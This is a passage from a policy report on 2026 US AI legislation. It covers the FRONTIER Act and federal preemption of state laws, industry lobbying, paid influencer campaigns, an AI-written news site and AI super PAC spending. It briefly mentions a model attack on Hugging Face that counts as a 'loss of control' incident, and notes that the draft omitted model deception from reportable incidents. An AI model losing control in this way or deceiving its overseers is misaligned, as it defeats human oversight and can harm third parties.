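The draft would have written much of the three state laws into federal law. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety protocols, report incidents and hire licensed private auditors to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Violations could have cost $1 million a day. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, state attorneys general would have shared enforcement, and CAISI's funding would have risen from $15 million to $100 million a year.

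In return, states would have been unable for three years to enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Laws on the use of AI, general laws and ordinary lawsuits over harm would have remained. The federal audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, so companies would have had a single standard only for that period.

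The draft was a stronger safety standard than the state laws in some ways and a weaker one in others. It allowed 15 days to report an incident, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. It also did not list deception by a model as a reportable incident. But it required reports even when no one had been hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control.

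Bullock (2026), who works on AI law at the institute LawAI, makes the best safety case for federal rules in *Congress Should Do Something*. Bullock notes that xAI meets California's requirements with a bare, general protocol, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The Commerce Department could have set minimum standards under the federal draft. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, with no licensing system. Bullock expects this to reward the least demanding auditors.

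Yet Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because its preemption could reach so far. The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model was safe to deploy. A state law requiring chatbots not to encourage self-harm in children, for example, might address the company offering the chatbot. But if the company could comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the law regulated development. Bullock relies on *Harris*, in which the Supreme Court looked past the wording of California's sales ban to its effect on slaughterhouses. He thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden Colorado's new law and a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

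Trahan's office described the three frontier laws as ones the bill would "federalize" and listed others as preempted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found no such distinction in the bill. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the bill would turn the floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. States can add protections above a floor but not above a ceiling. The two sides find this point hard to compromise on because only a ceiling would end the patchwork of state laws.

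A commission of House Democrats said the draft could not be the basis for productive talks, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry groups, labour and civil society. Anthropic asked that courts read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favour.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July after seven weeks of comments. Its preemption clause covers only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models, outside audits of that risk, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the clause targets. The bill preserves state laws protecting minors and state rules on how businesses use AI.

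The FRONTIER Act's sponsors presented it as a remedy for a patchwork of state laws. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Peters praising uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The bill would replace only three state laws, all similar. A stronger justification for it is that it would give the federal government powers no state has.

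A new Commerce Department official would license auditors and set minimum standards for safety protocols. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last up to 45 days based on a preliminary finding and up to 90 days based on a final one. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

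Developers have a reason to want that last provision. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, and there was no established procedure for challenging the decision. Repealing every state law would not have protected Anthropic from this federal action.

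The bill would also change which companies have duties. It defines "large" developers as those with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. A startup with $60 million in revenue that had spent $1.2 billion would have only the lighter duties under SB 53, but the federal bill would require it to publish a protocol and pay for a yearly audit. A company with $600 million in revenue that had spent $400 million would have the heavier duties under SB 53, but not the federal bill's duties for large developers. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed auditor to assess their precautions continuously.

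Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the changes but still objected to the bill's terms. In its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson argued that states would lose their powers immediately, while the federal audit market would take years to establish. The bill also no longer limited preemption to three years. Employees would have no way to report violations of the new rules, and developers would decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified its release, unless the government intervened.

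Some of these problems come from timing rather than from federal regulation itself. Congress could leave a state's audit requirement in force until licensed federal auditors were at work. That would cost developers little, since Illinois's requirement does not begin until 2028 and many developers will need an auditor anyway.

### After the midterms

Congress did not vote on the bill before the November elections. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described a weak measure on AI's electricity costs as the only plausible action before then. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take their seats in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

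In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says that members of the new Congress have shown an appetite for heavy regulation, but any bill must still survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Londono sees room for a modest federal law. Congress could also pass no law at all, because supporters of the state laws have little reason to trade SB 53 and the RAISE Act for something weaker.

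Meanwhile, the executive branch is still trying to limit state laws and meeting resistance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). So the three frontier laws remain on the books as the year ends.

### OpenAI's reverse federalism

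OpenAI has adapted by seeking similar laws in several states, an approach its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism". If enough large states pass matching laws, developers get something close to a national standard without waiting for Congress. New York's adoption of California's wording shows that this can work, and weakens the argument that only federal preemption can prevent a patchwork of state laws.

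Stan (2026) notes in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC seeking a national framework that would override state rules, even as OpenAI asks California to strengthen a law it once fought. Critics conclude that the fight is over which government makes the rules, not what the rules contain. Stan goes further, suggesting that the constant is "who holds the pen", meaning who gets to write the rules.

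OpenAI's record partly supports this. In 2024 it objected more to California's authority than to SB 1047's provisions. It now accepts similar safety duties from New York and Illinois, and hopes Congress will adopt them too. Its president's political donations support the same goal, though they are not company policy. But OpenAI has also cared about what the laws contain, since it backed a liability shield in Illinois.

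The objection fits Andreessen Horowitz less well, because the firm criticised even SB 53. An investor with that view would favour a federal statute mainly if it required less than the state laws it replaced. A company that sincerely wanted one set of rules would accept SB 53's duties in a federal law, so the FRONTIER Act is a fair test of the opponents' motives. It offers uniform rules, but with audits and emergency powers that California's law does not have.

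### What supporters would accept from Congress

Supporters of the state laws disagree about how much federal preemption to accept. Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission, has denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt states. Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting with strong federal rules on the same subjects and leaves other state rules in place. He expected most of the AI safety community to support the June draft or stay neutral if its sponsors could show that it did only this.

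The FRONTIER Act comes close to that bargain, and it has won over some of these groups. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now called it the "strongest federal frontier bill to date" but conceded that it was not perfect. Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology policy, also backs it. ARI's objections are mostly about timing, expiry and protection for employees, all of which Congress could change while keeping a uniform standard.

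A federal law that seemed adequate in 2026 could soon be out of date as the technology changes, and state legislatures have acted much faster than Congress. Bullock worries less about losing today's state laws than about losing those that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. A three-year limit on preemption would force Congress to revisit the subject, but companies would have to plan for the possible return of state rules. The federal duties would need to last longer than the preemption, or both could lapse together.

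California's and New York's AI safety laws already let a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's when it reports incidents. The state's regulator must first designate the federal standard as substantially equivalent or stricter, and the developer must send the state a copy of the report. Congress has not yet passed a law that either state could designate.

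## How the campaigns were run and the accusations of coordination

Each side in these disputes has accused the other of running a coordinated campaign. The word can mean four different things:

- an open coalition, in which groups work together under their own names
- shared talking points, in which people repeat the same claims, whether or not anyone arranged it
- hidden funding, in which someone pays for a message and the audience does not know
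- false identity, in which the speaker is not who they claim to be

Open coalitions and shared talking points are ordinary, lawful politics. Hidden funding is often lawful too, but it misleads people about how independent a speaker is. Using a false identity deceives people even where it is legal. A campaign's openness doesn't determine whether its claims are true. Y Combinator openly organised the founders' letter of June 2024, but the letter's claim about prison was false.

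### Letters and lobbyists against SB 1047

The coalition against SB 1047 mostly campaigned openly. Andreessen Horowitz and the large developers wrote to Wiener under their own names. Y Combinator did not hide its part in organising the companies that signed its letter, though any that it had funded were not fully independent of it, because it owns shares in them.

Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz also set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. Advocacy groups of all kinds use form letters. A legislator who receives a thousand copies can tell that a thousand people objected enough to send one, but not whether any of them had read the bill. Sending form letters becomes astroturfing when someone invents the senders or hides who is behind the letters, and Transformer alleged neither.

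The firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to Lovely. The choice made sense because Newsom would decide whether to sign the bill. The hire was lawful, though few of the founders in whose name the firm campaigned could have afforded the same access.

Trade associations made the opposition look broader than it may have been. Transformer counted Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic as either lobbying against SB 1047 directly or belonging to a group that did, such as TechNet or the Consumer Technology Association. It added that a member does not necessarily share all of its association's positions. Anthropic, for example, is on the list but went on to negotiate amendments and give the bill qualified support.

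Transformer also pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI. This gave both firms an interest in a market leader, which they had less reason to publicize than their concern for small companies, though it does not make their charge of regulatory capture wrong.

### How the claims spread

The best evidence of shared talking points is a chain of citations in August 2024. Fei-Fei Li attacked the bill's "kill switch" in Fortune. Representatives Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Khanna and others wrote to Newsom against the bill. Nancy Pelosi then cited Li and the representatives when she came out against it, and OpenAI's letter to Wiener cited Pelosi and the representatives. A reader who saw all four statements might have thought they were independent, but the later ones drew on the earlier ones.

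Anyone can check those citations in the published letters, but it is harder to show that Andreessen Horowitz started the chain. Lovely writes that the firm encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill, but describes no particular conversation. The firm and its partner Martin Casado did not respond to his request for comment. Several of the politicians also had their own reasons to criticise the bill, since Lofgren sat on the House science committee and Pelosi and Khanna represented districts with many technology companies.

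Opponents repeated errors as well as arguments. The representatives wrote that the bill required companies to follow voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had not yet issued. Sunny Gandhi, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, replied that the guidance existed and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it.

Lovely's complaint about Li is closer to an accusation of hidden funding. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's AI company, then worth about $1 billion, and her article did not mention the investment. It should have, although an investment is not payment for an article, and many professors without such an investor shared her worry about academic access to open models.

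Lovely mainly accuses Andreessen Horowitz of making inaccurate claims. The firm said developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for dangerous purposes, but the bill at that point required only reasonable assurance. In a November 2023 letter to President Biden, the firm had claimed that researchers had resolved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of understanding how AI models reach their outputs. Casado later retracted that claim. These claims were misleading, but the firm made them under its own name, and opponents could answer them.

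### What lobbying records show

Federal law requires companies to report their lobbying spending every quarter. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 for 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Each reported about $3 million for 2025. Meta reported more than $24 million for 2024 and about $26 million for 2025.

Those totals cover all of a company's lobbying. Meta's include privacy, children's safety, competition and taxes, so they cannot be compared directly with the spending of a company that sells only AI. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is more useful. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer friendliest to state safety laws, spent about as much on lobbying in Washington as OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047.

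In California, a company that employs lobbyists reports its total lobbying spending each quarter and lists the bills it tried to influence, but does not divide the money among them. A filing can therefore show that a company lobbied on SB 1047, but not how much it spent on that bill. Adding up the totals of every company that listed the bill would overstate spending on it, because most of that money paid for work on other legislation.

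Federal lobbying reports leave out most of the activity that has since caused controversy. They cover contacts with officials and the work supporting those contacts, but generally not advertising or other attempts to mobilize the public. A company's report doesn't show how a trade association used the company's dues on a particular bill. The reports also don't show who funds "dark money" groups, which spend on politics without naming their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calls for stronger disclosure rules partly for that reason.

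### The campaign against the RAISE Act

The visible part of the campaign in New York was small. In late November 2025, while Hochul was deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act, the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM founded, used advertisements on Facebook and Instagram to warn that the act would hold back jobs. The Verge used Meta's public advertising library to put the cost of the advertisements at between $17,000 and $25,000 and their possible audience at more than two million people.

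The alliance openly put its name on the advertisements. But its members include universities such as Cornell and New York University as well as technology companies, and a reader could easily have assumed that they had all agreed to oppose the bill. Trade associations in California raised the same problem.

Private lobbying probably mattered more than the advertisements, because the governor was the only person the industry still had to persuade. New York's lobbying filings can show who worked on the bill, but they do not record what anyone said to her staff. The quarrel then moved into the 2026 elections, when a super PAC backed by AI investors and executives campaigned against Bores. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.)

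### Influencers paid to warn about China

The super PAC Leading the Future announced in August 2025 that it would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025) and the people who supported them. Its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was behind a campaign to pay social media influencers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that the campaign wanted influencers to promote American AI and discuss the danger that Chinese progress posed to jobs, data privacy and national security. The campaign had offered Lorenz herself money to take part, according to Lovely's newsletter Obsolete.

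The offer to Lorenz makes this one of the better established accusations of hidden funding. It is less clear how many people accepted the money without telling their followers. Leading the Future had publicly made the argument about China at its launch, but viewers of an unlabelled video would still have been misled about why the person on screen was making it. Federal rules require influencers to disclose payment for promoting a product, but the duty is much less clear when they promote a political opinion, so some of these posts may have been both misleading and lawful.

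OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the super PAC's main donors. In a June post quoted in Obsolete, the company wrote that Brockman acted in a personal capacity and that "OpenAI does not direct the activities of LTF". This statement addresses who was responsible for the influencer campaign but does not deny that it took place.

A larger investigation followed in November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, by Philip Dowdell, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share articles about AI. Dowdell traced their posts through shortened links. Each link passed through an intermediate address that recorded which influencer and campaign had sent the reader, then led to the article. Many of the links ended in a tag naming Urban Legend, a marketing firm that promised influencers fees for tracked clicks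 and sign-ups in its 2023 terms.

Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts that used this system and at least two dozen AI campaigns, though most of the posts were unrelated to AI. One influencer, who had shared more than a hundred of the links, posted a referral link to the firm with an invitation to become "a paid influencer". Urban Legend declined to comment.

The links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but they do not identify its clients. Only one post both carried an advertisement label and named Build American AI. Dowdell connected other campaigns to Innovation Council Action, a dark money group linked to David Sacks, partly because those campaigns promoted articles by one of the group's advisers. Some campaigns suited Nvidia's interests, but that is not evidence that Nvidia paid for them.

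The messages also conflicted. Many attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" or defended the sale of Nvidia chips to China, but three messages promoted articles that took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI. That pattern fits a marketing firm with several clients better than a single industry campaign, since a group acting for OpenAI would be unlikely to pay people to attack it.

Build American AI has also claimed nearly a million "grassroots" supporters. According to Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, it built the list through extensive paid advertising. The supporters may be real and sincere, but a paid recruitment drive is poor evidence of a spontaneous movement, and calling them "grassroots" comes close to astroturfing.

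### The Acutus news site

Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that publishes Model Republic. In April 2026 he investigated a news site called The Wire by Acutus after Nathan Calvin of Encode forwarded him an odd request for comment. The sender called himself Michael Chen and offered only a written interview. Johnston could not find a reporter by that name connected with the site.

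Acutus had published 94 articles since its launch on 29 December 2025, without bylines or named editors. An AI-detection tool classed 69% of them as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Detection tools make mistakes, but Johnston had better evidence in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. It contained a "Generate Story Draft" button, a box for background information for the AI, and fields for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask.

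The site's public database showed that the articles received little human editing. All the corrections to a typical article were dealt with in 44 seconds, and someone published it about 10 seconds later. The site's automated reviewer had marked 42 articles as needing revision, but the site published them anyway.

At least one person, the Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, seems to have believed that Acutus was a normal publication. He wrote that he had been glad to share his thoughts with what he called a group of independent journalists. An article about the AI safety advocate John Sherman did more obvious harm. It reported that after Sherman talked on a podcast about people burning down data centres, Acutus contacted his consulting clients to ask whether they would continue to work with him.

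There is very strong evidence that a site calling its work "independent reporting" presented software as journalists to the people it approached. The practice may still have been lawful. California's law on undisclosed bots, for example, applies when someone uses a bot to sell something or influence a vote, and an interview request probably does neither.

It is less clear who paid for Acutus. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site, and two of them were written or shared by Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs. Acutus covered several subjects that mattered to Novus's clients, and it quoted Hynes in one article without mentioning any connection. Novus's clients include Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. About 14 of the site's articles (15%) were about AI, and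 Johnston thought they shared the super PAC's talking points.

Each step of that argument is plausible, but a public relations firm can work for a consultant without working for all of the consultant's other clients. Johnston acknowledged the uncertainty with "If I'm right", and his article includes no comment from Hynes or Novus. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the links "not a smoking gun".

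In a reply quoted in Obsolete, Leading the Future wrote that it had not known about the platform, that a third-party vendor appeared to have used it "without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. The reply strengthened the case by making it probable that someone working for the super PAC had used Acutus. There is still no proof that anyone at the super PAC asked for this or knew about it, or that OpenAI made any payment.

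Later accounts were less careful about how many of the articles seemed to be advocacy. Johnston had judged that more than a third read like paid advocacy, but by August, Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) described almost all of them as supporting issues and companies that Novus represented. It also reported that the site had published nothing since the story broke.

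People rarely linked to the site, so it probably persuaded few readers directly. But its claims could have reached people through other outlets or chatbots' answers, which may have been the operators' aim. They offered its articles free to other publishers and gave AI companies' web crawlers broad permission to read them.

### The "Jonathan Doomer" account

The most serious accusation is that people connected to the super PAC Leading the Future ran an account posing as one of their opponents. In June 2026 Lorenz and Johnston linked Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while @JonathanDoomer appeared to be one of those people and used violent language. Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, @JonathanDoomer answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call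 911". Figures associated with the super PAC had blamed such rhetoric for the attack.

If the accusation is true, the use of false identities was particularly harmful because it would have made opponents look dangerous for words none of them had written. Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* presents the accusation as fact in its headline, but its text more cautiously describes a network of accounts "tied to people connected to" the super PAC.

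Tech Oversight's evidence mainly concerns who spread the content. It reports that affiliates of Leading the Future, including Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's leaders, did nearly all of the sharing, and that Jason Kwon of OpenAI shared some too. Sharing a post does not show who wrote it, and an account that caricatures "doomers" could be one person's crude satire. Proof would have to come from account records, payments or someone involved.

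QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign against the super PAC Leading the Future, lists both the account and Acutus among the things watchdogs have "allegedly" caught the super PAC doing. "Allegedly" is the right word for the claim about the account. Tech Oversight presents a remark by Chris Lehane, "That's not OpenAI", as a response to the charge, but he made it weeks earlier about the super PAC in general. Neither Tech Oversight nor Obsolete quotes a reply from Leading the Future about the accounts.

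Johnston is not a neutral investigator. OpenAI had subpoenaed his organisation the year before, and he writes that an anonymous account had targeted him with AI-generated posts. That is a reason to check his conclusions, which others can do because he published much of the underlying evidence about Acutus.

### Whether the super PAC speaks for OpenAI

Johnston and Tech Oversight often treat Leading the Future as part of OpenAI. There is some basis for this. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Obsolete, Brockman, Lehane and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs took part in early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policies. Obsolete also reports that Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, called OpenAI a funder in a June text message to a Transformer journalist. OpenAI continued to deny being a funder.

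An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that the super PAC and the company's policy team had "entirely opposite views on certain issues". OpenAI's record supports that to some extent, because the company backed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, while the super PAC campaigned against the act's sponsor. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, replied that congressional offices nevertheless hear the super PAC as "the real voice of OpenAI".

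Brockman's donations are in public records. The main public evidence that OpenAI itself paid for Build American AI is Leamer's text message, which came from an interested party and is not a financial record. The evidence so far supports calling Leading the Future a super PAC that Brockman, OpenAI's president, helps to fund, but not calling it OpenAI's own. Still, Brockman could presumably object to its methods and has not done so in public.

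### A trip to Austin

In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit tied to the technology industry, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that they met executives from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. The staffers included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the Republican whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of Representatives Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who help lead the House Democrats' work on AI.

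Four days after they returned, Obernolte and Trahan published their draft of the Great American AI Act. The institute's parent organisation, the Information Technology Industry Council, lobbies for federal preemption, and its chief executive, Jason Oxman, praised the draft.

The timing is less suspicious than it looks, because the draft ran to 269 pages and most of it must have been written before the trip. Foushee also later denounced all efforts to preempt state laws, which counts against the idea that the industry bought her support. More plausibly, the companies got to know aides who would take their calls when the bill was being amended.

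Nobody seems to have hidden the trip, and the institute posted a photograph of it on X. House rules allow private groups to pay for staff travel if the ethics committee approves it in advance and the aides disclose it afterwards. Groups that employ lobbyists can generally pay only for very short trips, which gives trade associations one reason to have separate institutes. The arrangement should be classed with open coalitions and is lawful, but consumer and parents' groups can rarely afford to do the same.

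### The accusation that donors bought the safety movement

Opponents of regulation have made similar accusations against safety groups. Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said in 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was spending $1 billion to turn the public against AI, as reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytbur, 2025).

The claim of a donor-funded network is partly true, since many safety groups depend on a few wealthy donors, including Open Philanthropy. Even Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, grants that "a large number of well-funded groups" are trying to spread their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism.

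Most of the safety side's funding is public, however. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and the official bill analyses list the groups that sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53. By the standard applied to Y Combinator's letter, this is an open coalition with shared talking points. But nonprofits that campaign for regulation can also keep their donors private, which makes some of the spending harder to trace and exposes these groups to the same objection as Build American AI.

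The Austin trip has a parallel in the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a fellowship funded largely by Open Philanthropy. Politico reported in 2023 that Horizon was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. A fellow who spends a year in an office has far more opportunity to influence a bill than a company that hosts an aide for three days, so anyone troubled by the trip should be at least as troubled by the fellowship. Like the trip, this was done openly, since Horizon publicly names its funders and fellows.

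A cruder form of the accusation spread in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone within the decade. Users of X accused those raising such warnings of joining a paid influence campaign, which some said was meant to promote left-wing politics and others said was meant to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Obsolete replied that no astroturf campaign could have produced the more than 100 million views that Coxon's message received in a day. This defence is weak because paid promotion can also spread a sincere message. It is stronger evidence against the accusation that the accusers have not identified a payment to Coxon, and that he gave up a job at one of the companies he was supposedly helping.

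Some covert campaigning against the AI industry has taken place. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company had banned. One group had produced social media comments and images claiming that new data centres were raising families' electricity bills. The evidence that the campaign used false identities comes from OpenAI, which had access to the accounts' activity but also has an interest in the debate. The case does not connect safety groups or the state bills to China, and many Americans who hold the same view about electricity prices have never seen those posts.

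### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had already used the courts to look for hidden funding. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to change its corporate structure, it sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it. The groups included Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the change, and the Midas Project.

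Nathan Calvin of Encode made his subpoena public that October. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had delivered it to his home at dinner time, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had spent much of that year campaigning for SB 53. Kwon answered that Encode's support for Musk in court had raised reasonable questions about who was funding Encode and whether Musk was involved. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

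It was fair for OpenAI to ask in the lawsuit whether Musk was funding or coordinating with the groups it subpoenaed. Musk had a commercial interest in hurting OpenAI, and a decade earlier he had given $10 million to one of the groups, the Future of Life Institute. But a request limited to payments from Musk and contacts with him would have answered the question. Messages between Encode and legislators about a safety bill were lawful advocacy, and demanding them could discourage small groups from talking to legislators.

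Kwon gave no evidence in his reply that Musk had paid for Encode's work, and Encode refused to hand over the documents. Not everyone at OpenAI approved. Joshua Achiam, a senior employee who has since left, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

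## Election spending by the AI industry and its results

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC network with about $100 million in announced funding. It backs candidates for Congress who would override state AI laws with a single set of national rules. Supporters of stronger regulation responded with a rival network, Public First, whose largest known donor is Anthropic. By the November 2026 elections, AI super PACs had spent more than $70 million on House and Senate races.

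### How Leading the Future works

Leading the Future raises most of the network's money and passes much of it to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic contests and American Mission for Republican ones, so the same donors can appeal to both parties' voters. Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres, began running ads in October 2026. The network also includes Build American AI, the nonprofit behind the influencer campaign.

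Four people supplied 93% of the disclosed money. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the researcher Molly White's tracker of technology money, puts the total raised at $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them.

By April 2026 the network claimed a larger sum, more than $140 million raised by it and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may include undisclosed gifts to Build American AI and pledges that donors had not yet paid.

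Leading the Future copied its design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist. Fairshake built up a very large fund before the 2024 elections and used it to attack a few critics of the industry and help friendly candidates in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year, Fairshake took the credit, and other politicians could see that they might lose their own seats if they opposed the industry.

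Fairshake also spread smaller sums among candidates who were almost certain to win, which rewards loyalty and produces a high success rate. For 2026, Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by difficulty and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Brown also won a Senate seat again, despite $64 million of crypto money spent against him.

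### Public First and the newer groups

Public First has the same structure. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy. Former Republican congressman Chris Stewart of Utah leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*.

The parent organisation is the nonprofit Public First Action. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy (WYSU, 2026). Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, puts the company's gifts at $40 million by November. Dario Amodei separately gave $1 million to the network.

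Most of the nonprofit's other donors are unknown. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group announced in June that it had raised $80 million, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. If both figures are right, about $60 million came from donors the group does not have to identify.

Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit must not use Anthropic's money for elections. The nonprofit can still spend that money on its other work and so keep more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

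Two newer groups focus on defeating candidates. Guardrails Alliance, which draws on AI company employees and unions of teachers and professors, says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". Tomorrow Together, led by Democratic campaign veterans, announced $4 million in spending in October. Both mostly attacked Republicans, unlike Public First, which tried to build support for regulation in both parties.

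### The New York primary

Alex Bores was Leading the Future's first big target because he had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. In 2026 he ran for Congress in the 12th District, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Chamber of Progress founder Adam Kovacevich said the intended message to other politicians was that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Public First's message was that it would stand by such people.

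Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores through Think Big. Super PACs that favour safety rules spent about $19 million supporting him, by Rogelberg's count. Estimates of Public First's share differ. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts it at about $15 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from Leading the Future and Public First together, which would put Public First's share at about $13 million. On any of these figures, more AI money was spent supporting Bores than opposing him.

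He lost anyway. In the Democratic primary on 23 June, Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote and Bores came second. Lasher used his victory speech to tell the "two big AI companies" that he would not be taking his cues from either of them. (OpenAI has denied funding Leading the Future, though its president did.)

But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too. He also wanted a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. If Leading the Future spent its $8.2 million to keep the act's supporters out of Congress, it failed, because the winner was also a supporter.

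The result looks better for the network if it aimed to punish the bill's sponsor as a warning to others. Even then, it is hard to credit the money with the defeat, because Lasher was already the favourite and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into supporting him. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said only that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

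Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash against its attacks brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores did become better known, but he also had about $19 million of outside support, so his rise in the polls does not show that voters were reacting against the attacks.

Leading the Future has not campaigned as heavily against any other candidate as it did against Bores. By Citation Needed's count, he accounts for virtually all of the money it has spent opposing candidates. It spent little or nothing attacking Wiener, the author of both California bills, who won a House seat in November. Other legislators therefore have one example to learn from, a race in which a supporter of the same law won the seat.

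### The November results

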